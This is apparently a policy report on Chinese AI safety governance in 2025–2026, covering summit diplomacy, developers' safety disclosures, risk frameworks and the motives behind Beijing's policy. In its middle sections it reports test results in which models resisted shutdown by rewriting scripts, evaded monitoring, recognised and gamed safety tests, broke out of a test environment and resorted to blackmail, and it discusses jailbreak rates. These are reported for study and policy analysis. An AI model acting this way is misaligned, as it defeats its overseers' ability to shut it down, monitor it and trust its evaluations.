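The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions AI in one sentence. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Thorbecke quoted the same sentence with "security risks", so the ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", was now present in diplomacy between the two leaders.

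Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed more specifically that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. If both sides accept that, it goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese readout does not mention military decisions, whereas both governments recorded their agreement in 2024. Xi's phrase about human control could include the armed forces, but he has used it about AI in general since 2023. "Major" and "involved" are also undefined. An officer who approves a thousand targets in a few minutes is involved but has little control. Thorbecke called Bessent's version "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. That is a fair description of the wording, but an even weaker commitment would be worth more if both sides had put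 it in writing.

The two presidents also differed in public on rules. Trump told reporters that he and Xi saw a need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. At the summit itself, he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing America's lead. He was not necessarily contradicting himself, since he could support an arrangement between two governments while opposing global rules, but Beijing had little indication of what he would accept.

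In the same interview, Bessent called the American lead in AI the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chen Yixin had said much the same about American models in September. Each government now treats the other's best models as a cyber threat and its own progress as part of its defense. Both therefore have a reason to talk, but they have a stronger reason to keep developing their own models.

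The Chinese readout does not say whether the planned November round of the AI dialogue took place. Neither the readout nor Bessent's account gives an alert threshold, a contact office or a procedure for the incident channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

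## What Chinese developers test, publish and withhold, 2025 to 2026

An alert channel between Washington and Beijing is useful only if developers find out what their models can do and report it. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies pledged to test their models before release and to disclose the models' limits and risks, but they published very little for most of the next two years. In the autumn of 2026, five leading developers each opened their models to more testing or limited what they released.

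### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, looked for published safety tests from nine Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. It reviewed 857 models that they released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, and counted a model as having a published test only if it could match a result to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the main figures. The second and third rows of the table are calculated from those figures by subtraction.

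| What the developer published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for the model, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result for the model, but only later | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Thorbecke describes the 3.6 percent as releases that a safety report "accompanied", but most of the 31 results came after launch, when customers were already using the models.

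In other ways the count is harsh on developers. It averages about 95 releases per company, so many of the 857 must be small models or minor updates, for which a developer might reasonably rely on earlier tests. Companies could also have tested models without publishing the results. The safety assessments in their CAC filings, for example, go only to regulators and mostly concern content. The study therefore cannot show how much testing took place, only how much was published. Still, unpublished results are of little use to a hospital deciding whether to download a model.

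Seven of the nine companies had signed the 2024 pledge, if the signature of ByteDance's cloud business counts for the whole group. Many of the releases came before the pledge, so the 3.6 percent figure does not measure how often companies broke it.

### Yellow lines and red lines

The pledge lacked thresholds. Seven months later, in July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework that included thresholds, as an example for developers to adopt. It is separate from TC260's similarly named Framework and is also voluntary.

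The Shanghai framework sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone needs only ordinary precautions. A yellow line is an early warning, after which the developer should add safeguards and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on further development or public release. *Towards AI-45° Law*, a paper from December 2024, had already proposed yellow lines as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so American practice directly influenced this part of Chinese safety work. The "45°" stands for the idea that a model's safety should improve as fast as its abilities.

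*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses biology to explain how the thresholds work. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Testers assess how close a model is to that line with question sets such as WMDP-Bio, which covers knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, but a high score does not prove that a beginner could grow a dangerous virus with the model's help. Someone still has to judge how much help counts as lowering a barrier.

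The Shanghai laboratory tested a group of leading models in seven risk areas and published the results the same month, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line, and none reached even the yellow line for cyberattacks or for uncontrolled AI research, in which AI systems develop other AI without adequate supervision. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The cyberattack result was soon outdated, since by July 2026 analysts at RANE were comparing Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to Anthropic's Mythos.

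Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the Shanghai tests as evidence that China cared about the same risks as American laboratories. Lingua Sinica's *china chatbot 26* objected that the paper was in English and did not count politically sensitive output as a safety risk, although such output is a large part of what the CAC itself tests for. The objection is fair about what the Chinese state requires, but Clark's point holds for the Shanghai researchers, who chose to test for dangers when no regulator required it.

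In a second edition, the two organizations specified red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In November 2026 Concordia and Zhipu added a companion for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that many safeguards assume the developer still controls the model, which is no longer true once the weights are published. It therefore keeps the same red and yellow lines but says developers of open models should act on weaker signs of danger. How much weaker depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope.

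The companion framework also covers unintended harm. For example, if a clinic retrains an open model on harmless patient records, the training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests without anyone noticing. On deliberate misuse, Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need expensive computers to run and retrain, so for now the danger comes mainly from attackers with money and skill.

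They leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that open release worsens it. That is questionable, since they warn elsewhere that one flawed base model can spread its faults, such as the ability to fool monitoring, to many products. Users of downloaded copies might never install a correction. Zhipu also has a commercial interest in rules that leave room for open release. Still, it endorsed the principle that openly released models like its own need a wider margin of safety.

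### Five companies in the autumn of 2026

Tencent launched its Hy4 model on November 4. Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights and system cards within days, with a stated focus on cybersecurity and biological safety. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Hy4's was 81 pages long and included independent evaluations of frontier risks. According to Thorbecke, no other major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations.

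Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers. This protection suits an open model because it stays with the weights, whereas users can run the model without a filter. But it also makes the model less useful to companies that defend networks, because they need knowledge of attacks too. Someone with enough computing power could also train the missing knowledge back in.

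DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to test its V4 Pro model, and the resulting report, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), came out on November 26. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and manipulation, as well as whether the model could escape human control, which press accounts present as its subject. The two sides agreed on the fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. Concordia compared the model with DeepSeek's previous version, Zhipu's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

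In all five areas, V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and open models. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with tasks such as fixing a failed laboratory experiment. It is debatable whether that already "lowers barriers" in the sense of the Shanghai red line, because the same help is useful to an honest student. The comparison with other models also doesn't establish whether the best of them are safe.

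The results on safeguards were worse. Concordia tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, the filters that a developer puts around a hosted model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. When testers persistently tried to get around its refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points. People who run the model on their own computers have no guardrails unless they add their own.

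Concordia AI found that V4 Pro often recognized the shutdown test as a test, and advised caution in interpreting the 40 percent result. A model that detects a test might behave better than usual, or might respond as if the situation were a game, so the result does not predict what it would do in ordinary use. Concordia also tested the model only through its online interface, so it could not measure what a criminal could do by retraining the weights, which is one of the main dangers in the framework that Concordia wrote with Zhipu that same month.

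DeepSeek deserves credit for paying for a report with such unflattering numbers. However, the 0813 in the model's name appears to stand for August 13, which would mean the report came out three months after the model. On October 28, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had already described similar findings by a Chinese safety group, possibly Concordia itself. The group found stronger controls than in earlier DeepSeek models, but the latest model could still disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring.

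Less is known about the other three companies, which Thorbecke covers in a sentence each. Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more demanding step than publishing a report because it makes the product worse at something customers may want. But without test scores from before and after, outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot removed a dangerous ability or only weakened it.

Zhipu carried out security reviews of GLM 5.3 and then released its weights in stages. A staged release gives a developer time to find faults and halt the release before the last stage, but offers no protection after that.

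Alibaba added new guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Of the five cases, this is the weakest evidence of caution. Closed models can earn more, so Alibaba had a reason to keep that version closed even without safety concerns.

### Measuring loss of control

Chinese researchers outside these companies also tested for loss of control. A Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University examined five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of losing human control were already present and measurable, according to Thorbecke. A larger study, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested ten Chinese and three American models. It came from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, both founding members of CnAISDA, with a co-author at Cambridge.

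They borrowed an idea from criminology, that harmful conduct requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak supervision. For each model they measured misaligned motives (M), such as self-preservation or power-seeking, harmful capability (C), such as hacking, and evasion of monitoring (E), such as deception or sabotage. They used 29 tasks and multiplied the three results:

Loss-of-control score = M × C × E

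Because the three scores are multiplied, one low score sharply reduces the result. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with bad motives and strong abilities (0.8 each) that monitors almost always catch (0.1) gets 0.064. A model rated 0.5 on all three gets 0.125, nearly twice as much. A simple average would make the first model look more dangerous.

To check whether the score predicts behavior, the researchers ran each model through 400 simulated cases in which it had a harmful goal and a chance to hide its actions. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the goal and an automated monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For individual scenarios it was 0.57, so the score is better at ranking models than at predicting what one will do in a given situation. The sample of models is small, and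 the team built the scenarios from the same categories as the tests, which probably made some agreement likely.

The study found no clear divide between Chinese and American models. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has similar abilities but failed more often, mainly because the two differed in how well they evaded monitoring. Alibaba's Qwen models became more capable when they reasoned at length before answering, but their misaligned motives also grew stronger. All 13 models tested were older than those Chinese companies released in the autumn.

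Such tests are getting harder to trust. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never detecting a test to detecting one nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that a scenario was probably fictional. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported from its monitoring for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

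### Foreign tests and the American comparison

Foreign evaluators have mostly found that Chinese models are easy to misuse. CAISI, the American government's testing center, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, against 8 percent for American models. Other testers reached compatible conclusions, which matters because CAISI's orders to assess adversaries' AI give Chinese readers some reason to suspect its motives. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI found the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro very weak in May 2026. Concordia, a Chinese group that DeepSeek was paying, also found that a later version became much less safe under attack. The British AI Security Institute's tests in August raised a different concern when Kimi K3 got past the limits of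 its test environment, according to The Straits Times.

The leading American laboratories are well ahead of Chinese developers on publication. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually issue a system card or model card with a major release, and some of these cards include unflattering findings. Huang and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that Claude Opus 4 could resort to blackmail and corporate espionage in simulations. However, SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, and if it had counted every small American model the same way, the American share would surely be well below 100 percent.

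Comparing only open models is fairer, because their developers all lose control over their weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related words in the documentation of such models and found that Meta and Google used them more often than Alibaba's Qwen team. Word counts are a crude measure, and more text about safety does not necessarily give users more usable information. The same study found that safety sections often consist of general warnings, with no account of how anyone tested the model or how it failed.

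The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked no Chinese company in the top three, but the reviewers praised practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reporting. They said these gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. In the next edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the reviewers found Zhipu more transparent than other Chinese developers. They also told Meta to make the thresholds in its safety framework measurable and have the framework audited, so vague thresholds are not limited to Chinese companies.

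Developers in the two countries also withhold different things. American laboratories publish more about their tests but keep the weights of their strongest models private. Chinese laboratories have published fewer tests but more weights, which lets outsiders examine a model without asking permission. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits of openness, and some research on what happens inside a model is impossible without the weights. Publishing weights does make a model more transparent, but it shifts the work of finding dangers to outsiders, who can only begin after release.

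### Why the companies changed

Regulation alone does not explain the new measures. No Chinese rule required Tencent to publish a system card or DeepSeek to commission an outside test for biological risks. Companies register voluntarily for CAICT's evaluations, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The state-led benchmark that officials began building in July covers problems such as data leaks and false output, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). But companies could see stricter rules coming, including the export controls and the planned AI law. Zhipu's review and staged release fit this explanation best, since the commerce ministry wanted a say before some weights went public, though there is no public evidence that the ministry ordered the review.

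Demand from foreign customers better explains the reports. The title of DeepSeek's assessment uses "systemic risk", the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. EU rules apply to foreign developers that offer models there, and Concordia's five test areas closely match the risks in the EU's code of practice. The European AI Office had selected Concordia AI as one of 20 organizations for a workshop on what qualifies an outside evaluator. A European bank choosing between two cheap Chinese models might well prefer the one with an independent report. Foreign demand is a weaker explanation for what Moonshot and Tencent did, because customers seldom ask a developer to make a model less capable.

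Companies also watch each other. All five that acted were among the nine in the SemiAnalysis study, which Reuters reported less than a month before Tencent launched Hy4. That was probably too little time to arrange and complete the outside tests, but the coverage may have made publishing them more attractive. Once Tencent and DeepSeek had outside evaluations, rivals without one were under more pressure to explain why.

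Alarm is the best explanation for the limits on hacking ability. By autumn the world had seen Mythos and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and a Chinese developer whose open model helped criminals attack a hospital could expect anger from Beijing as well as from abroad. Fear of blame and fear of the harm itself would both lead a company to limit its model, so the limits don't show which fear was the reason. There is less evidence that alarm about loss of control changed what companies released. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said that self-improving AI systems would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe, but none of the five companies is known to have held back a model because it resisted shutdown.

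Developers who worry about AI do not necessarily slow down. In September Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes models run fast on chips, wrote in a widely read blog post that AI would soon be as good at that work. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu worried about lost jobs and about a few companies controlling the best AI, and especially did not want Anthropic to be one of them. But Liu saw no point in holding DeepSeek back, writing "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because other companies would build the same models anyway.

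## How well concern, signaling and competition explain the record

Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, worried about AI but kept making it faster. Governments can also fear AI while advancing it, so a leader's warning is poor evidence of what drives policy, and the government's later actions are better evidence. A government that feared AI would make many of the same moves as one that wanted prestige, technological parity or political control, but a government's motive would affect when it acted, whom it addressed and what it gave up.

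### Four arguments about motive

The argument from concern has three premises: Chinese leaders believe that advanced AI could do enormous harm, they expect the harm to reach China, and they think Chinese policy can reduce it. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns about superhuman AI, collects official statements that support the first premise. In July 2023, for example, three months before Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". The memo lists only encouraging statements, so it cannot show how typical they are. The third premise was doubtful in 2023, when the most capable models were American and China could not regulate them. A worried government might therefore sensibly have put diplomacy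 first.

According to the argument from status, countries that help write the rules for AI, which are still being written, gain influence and easier access to markets. A reputation for responsibility helps a country take part. Wong and Fedasiuk add that Beijing gets these benefits even if its engagement is more performance than substance. China Media Project found an unusually frank official commentary saying that the second AI Safety Governance Framework would "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and help Chinese AI expand abroad.

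On the catch-up view, China's leaders think AI will decide national power, know that China is behind, and expect any binding limit to keep it there. Safety language then requires little of them and gives them a respectable reason to attack American export controls. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets China's position paper on AI governance this way because the position paper endorses general principles but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, similarly argues in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* that China calls for openness because it still needs foreign models, chips and knowledge.

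The desire for political control would give the Party a reason to regulate AI even without a rival or a risk of catastrophe. The Party treats any technology that informs or organizes people as a political risk, and generative AI can do both. China Media Project describes sample test questions, marketed as a supplement to the chatbot standard, that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. It also found that 10 of the 17 companies behind the December 2024 pledge had helped with the standard, and concluded that "safety" probably means much the same in the pledge as in the standard. The overlap shows that these companies knew what the CAC expected, but the conclusion goes too far, since a company can use the word differently in two documents.

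### What each motive would lead to

| | Fear of the risks | Wish for status | Catching up | Party control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After evidence of dangerous abilities | Around summits, or when Washington withdraws | Rules loosen when China falls behind | Soon after a technology reaches the public |
| Audience | Developers at home; countries with stronger models | Foreign governments | Chinese industry | Chinese platforms and users |
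| Legal force | Binding tests for the most capable models | Declarations and new organizations | Voluntary guidance | Binding rules on content and identity |
| Money | Laboratories and testers | Conferences, training and aid | Chips, data centers and adoption | Monitoring and censorship |
| Costs accepted | Delayed releases, lost sales | Small costs that foreigners can see | Large costs for self-reliance, few for safety | Slower launches, weaker products |

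The next table applies these expectations to the main Chinese moves since 2021.

| Move | Fits best | Fits worst | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on feeds, deepfakes and chatbots | Control | Catching up | Binding, domestic and mostly about content |
| Softer chatbot rules, July 2023 | Catching up | Concern | Hardest technical duties dropped, bans on speech kept |
| Xi's 2023 initiative | Status | Control | Foreign audience, no duties for the state |
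| Plenum sentence and emergency plan | Concern | Status | Written for Chinese officials |
| TC260's three Frameworks | Concern | Catching up | Detail on deception and shutdown, but no force |
| Company pledge | Status | Control | Close to the Seoul text, without its thresholds |
| CnAISDA | Status | Control | English website, no known budget |
| Action Plan and WAICO | Status | Concern | Training and access, no power to test |
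| AI Plus and the chip funds | Catching up | Concern | Targets and money for growth only |
| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Catching up | Status | Risks foreign goodwill to keep technology at home |
| Incident channel with Washington | Concern | Control | Useful only if both sides expect accidents |

Several of these placements could reasonably have been different. For instance, an official who wanted to protect the Party would also have put AI in the emergency plan. The table leaves out the 2026 rules on AI companions because they fit none of the four motives well. They look like ordinary consumer protection, which China would probably want whatever it thought about superintelligence or the United States.

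No single motive explains every row, and some of the most quoted evidence is no help in telling the motives apart. Xi's phrase about keeping AI "always under human control" is consistent with fear of AI, diplomacy or a wish to censor. In an invented example, an observer thinks it equally likely that Beijing is truly worried or only wants to look responsible. If a worried government would sign the Bletchley Declaration 95 percent of the time and an image-conscious one 90 percent, China's signature raises the probability of real worry from 50 percent to about 51 percent. A move that a worried government would make 40 percent of the time and an image-conscious one only 10 percent would raise it from 50 percent to 80 percent.

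### Cheap moves and expensive ones

Political scientists call these more informative moves costly signals, meaning actions that an insincere actor would find too burdensome. International relations scholars borrowed the idea from economics. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals into four types by when the sender bears the burden and whether that burden depends on what the sender does later. CSET applied the four types to AI in a 2023 brief.

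| Type of cost | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Closest Chinese case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Registration rules for algorithms, testing facilities | Chatbot filing |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Continuing checks on AI systems | CAICT's repeated evaluations, which companies join voluntarily |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | Public promises to test models | The company pledge, Xi's calls for human control |
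| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models | DeepSeek's paid outside test |

Quek also ran experiments on how observers react to signals. For three of the types of cost, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and credibility jumped only when the cost was high. With reducible costs, even a small cost made a signal more believable. If governments react as his subjects did, a long series of modest Chinese declarations should barely change minds in Washington. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an unflattering report was also a modest step, but it might change a few minds.

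Most of China's diplomatic proposals on AI safety have required it to give up very little. A government can even propose a treaty without giving up much if it doubts that others will accept. The Strategist notes that China and Russia proposed a draft treaty against weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014, but that few countries accepted it.

A government's willingness to make sacrifices isn't necessarily evidence of concern about catastrophe, because it may make the same sacrifices for another reason. China's chatbot filing requirement delays launches and makes products worse at discussing politics. This shows that the state will burden its own AI industry, which counts against a pure race to catch up, but a government interested only in censorship would accept the same drawbacks.

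The draft export controls raise the same difficulty. In the Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of open models, but has not yet done so. Foreign developers who build on Chinese models now have a reason to hesitate, so even the threat has a downside for Beijing. Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's collection when the controls were still a rumor, could not tell whether they came from worry about how AI systems behave or from fear of losing know-how. The draft published in October pointed more toward fear of losing know-how.

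A better test of concern would be a move that protects people from dangerous models without bringing political control or a commercial advantage. The state could fund a national testing body or require developers to hold back models above a stated level of danger, including those they use only internally, but it had done neither by early December 2026.

A Chinese company had come closer. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy that ties the release of its model weights to safety tests. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

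- If a model is less capable in a risk area than the strongest open-weight model already available, DeepSeek may release it.
- If it matches or exceeds that model, DeepSeek must do more analysis, add safeguards and give special approval.
- If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek may not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek also promises to test the weights without the filters it uses on its website. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval for the website does not count as approval for open release.

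This is a release threshold, which the 2024 pledge lacked. But it restricts DeepSeek little for now, because Concordia AI had just found DeepSeek's V4 Pro model less dangerous than the best open models in every area tested. The lower tiers also depend on what competitors do. If another company carelessly published a model that was very good at hacking, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one under its lightest rules. This is partly reasonable, because the second model would add little to the existing danger, but it lets the least careful developer set the standard. DeepSeek also judges its own compliance.

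The lack of costly signals from the state is limited evidence that its concern is insincere. A binding limit would hold Chinese companies back while American ones continued, so even a government that sincerely wanted one would have a reason not to impose it. Chinese officials may also be sincere but only mildly worried. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that human-level AI could escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely soon. People with that view would write about the risk but spend very little on it, which is close to what China has done.

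### What followed an American move, and what would have happened anyway

American companies and agencies act on AI so often that almost any Chinese announcement will come soon after an American action. The timing is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. The kind of American action also matters. Chip controls are part of the rivalry, but a new model such as Mythos would alarm even a country that had no quarrel with the United States, and a friendly country might copy the idea of a safety institute.

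| Chinese move | What came first abroad | What China already had | Likely without rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on feeds and deepfakes | Nothing that explains them | Years of internet regulation | Yes |
| Softer chatbot rules | ChatGPT | A stricter draft | Partly |
| Xi's 2023 initiative | Tighter chip controls, a day earlier | Ethical norms from 2021 | Yes, without the complaints about coercion |
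| TC260's Frameworks | Foreign research on deceptive models | The same norms | Yes, without the entry on export controls |
| Company pledge | The Seoul commitments | An industry pledge drafted in 2019 | Probably |
| CnAISDA | British and American institutes | Experts who wanted an institute | Probably |
| Action Plan | The White House plan, three days earlier | A conference date and most of the ideas | Yes |
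| Chip funds and self-reliance | Chip controls | Older industrial plans | On a smaller scale |
| Talks in 2026 | Mythos | One round of talks in 2024 | In some form |
| Draft export controls | American controls and accusations of copying | An existing control list | Much narrower |

Canada and France are not in a race with the United States, yet both set up safety institutes as networks of existing organizations, as China later did. Rivalry is therefore not needed to explain why CnAISDA exists.

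The softer chatbot rules of 2023 are harder to explain. ChatGPT had shown Chinese officials that China was behind, but Singer and colleagues connect the change to the Party's wish to revive growth after its Covid lockdowns. Both pressures favored softer rules in the same months, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

Rivalry also only partly explains the missing thresholds. The American companies that signed the Seoul commitments were competing with China and with one another, yet they promised to define intolerable risks. Washington has not gone much further than Beijing in making such promises binding. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an executive order of June 2026 began a federal process for evaluating the cyber abilities of frontier models, but the process was still voluntary and incomplete.

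Many Chinese scholars accept that rivalry shapes AI policy but blame this on Americans treating AI as a race. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that Washington fears China will catch up if the United States slows down, so containing China crowds out safety. He also warned against governance that locks in existing technological advantages. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese experts similarly suspect the United States of asking for guardrails when its lead is small and relying on pressure when its lead is large.

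Some Western writers partly agree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously acting as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. It quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that almost all of the story that China wants to win such a race came from people associated with the United States.

This argument is persuasive about superintelligence, since China's plans concentrate on chips and adoption, but less so about rivalry in general. China's security minister has called AI the main battlefield of technological competition, and the computer scientist Wen Gao, who has briefed the Politburo, called it the "strategic commanding height" for competition among major powers. Both were writing for Chinese readers, so they were not simply answering American rhetoric.

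### Nearing the frontier

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group says leaders paid more attention to safety as Chinese models approached the frontier, an explanation that depends less on hostility. She adds that a country that wants its models adopted abroad has more reason to show foreign customers that it shares their worries. She also notes that Xi dwelt on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before his Shanghai speech.

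The argument explains leaders and companies better than experts. Chinese scientists had been worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and TC260 wrote about AI seeking power in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models look competitive.

The timing also fits poorly with Lu's argument. R1 showed in January 2025 that China was close to the frontier, but over the next year Beijing mostly promoted adoption. The clearest changes came in 2026, when China was still fairly close. According to Geopolitechs, most estimates by then put Chinese models six to twelve months behind the best American ones. The bigger change was in hacking, where the best models anywhere had become much more capable. The growing danger of AI therefore explains the timing better than China's place in the race does.

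Treasury Secretary Bessent thought Beijing wanted guardrails because it was behind, which is almost the reverse of Lu's explanation. The two are easier to reconcile if they concern different fears. Leaders who fear another country's models will want better defenses, warnings and talks, even if their own country has no capable models. If they fear their own country's models, they will want tests and limits on release. Singer and colleagues point out that a failure in a Chinese laboratory would probably trouble Chinese leaders more than one at a foreign company whose products China blocks. Bessent's explanation therefore fits the incident channel, while Lu's fits the limits that Chinese developers adopted in the autumn.

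### Several motives at once

Several bodies with different motives shape China's AI policy. The CAC is responsible for content, the NDRC for growth, the foreign ministry for China's standing abroad and the Ministry of State Security for foreign threats. Many of the scientists who advise them worry about catastrophe. Asia Society names seven government bodies and the military among those with a stake in frontier AI, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate its risks.

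A proposal advances most easily in China when several groups want it for different reasons, as diplomats and scientists did with CnAISDA. A binding release threshold would satisfy scientists worried about AI risks, but it could slow growth, give diplomats little to announce and do nothing for content control. This would explain why China has issued many statements on AI safety but set few limits on frontier models, even if those statements are sincere.

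Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, who have studied CnAISDA most closely, think its experts' concern is sincere but that the government backs CnAISDA mainly for diplomatic reasons. They wrote in AI Frontiers that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that leaders cared about frontier risks. More than a year later, CnAISDA still had no such role.

Mixed motives can explain anything after the fact, so the idea is more useful if it also predicts where China will act next. It implies that China will adopt binding rules on frontier models first where safety coincides with another aim, and last where concern about safety is the only reason for them.

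The first such rules are most likely to address hacking. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) considers what might turn Beijing against open release. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the platforms they would need to reach people, and the largest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could, though this had not happened by August. Security officials, companies and scientists would then all have reason to support rules, since officials fear such attacks, companies lose money to them and scientists count them among the catastrophic risks. Rules for an AI that resists shutdown but has not yet hurt anyone would have much less support.

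Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees no contradiction in pursuing both competition and stability. In July she expected Beijing to keep supporting open models while increasing tests before release and tightening the rules on what developers could publish. The October draft and DeepSeek's policy have since moved partly in that direction, though the state has not made frontier safety tests compulsory.

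Arcesati is more cautious about what Xi himself fears. Near the end of his Shanghai speech, outside its main passage on safety, he asked countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to the official English text as quoted by MIRI. Arcesati describes this as his first known warning about losing control of AI specifically, but she is not sure that he means what Western safety researchers mean. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power as they come to rely on machines. If Xi shares that idea, he would want AI systems to obey, but he might be just as worried about citizens letting chatbots think for them.

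### Whether cheap pledges can bind later

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and much of its reasoning also applies to Chinese promises. Public commitments work through audience costs, the damage to a leader's reputation at home or abroad when he breaks his word, so a promise can bind him even if making it took no sacrifice. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Chinese leaders face even less of this pressure, because they do not stand in competitive elections and the Party controls the press.

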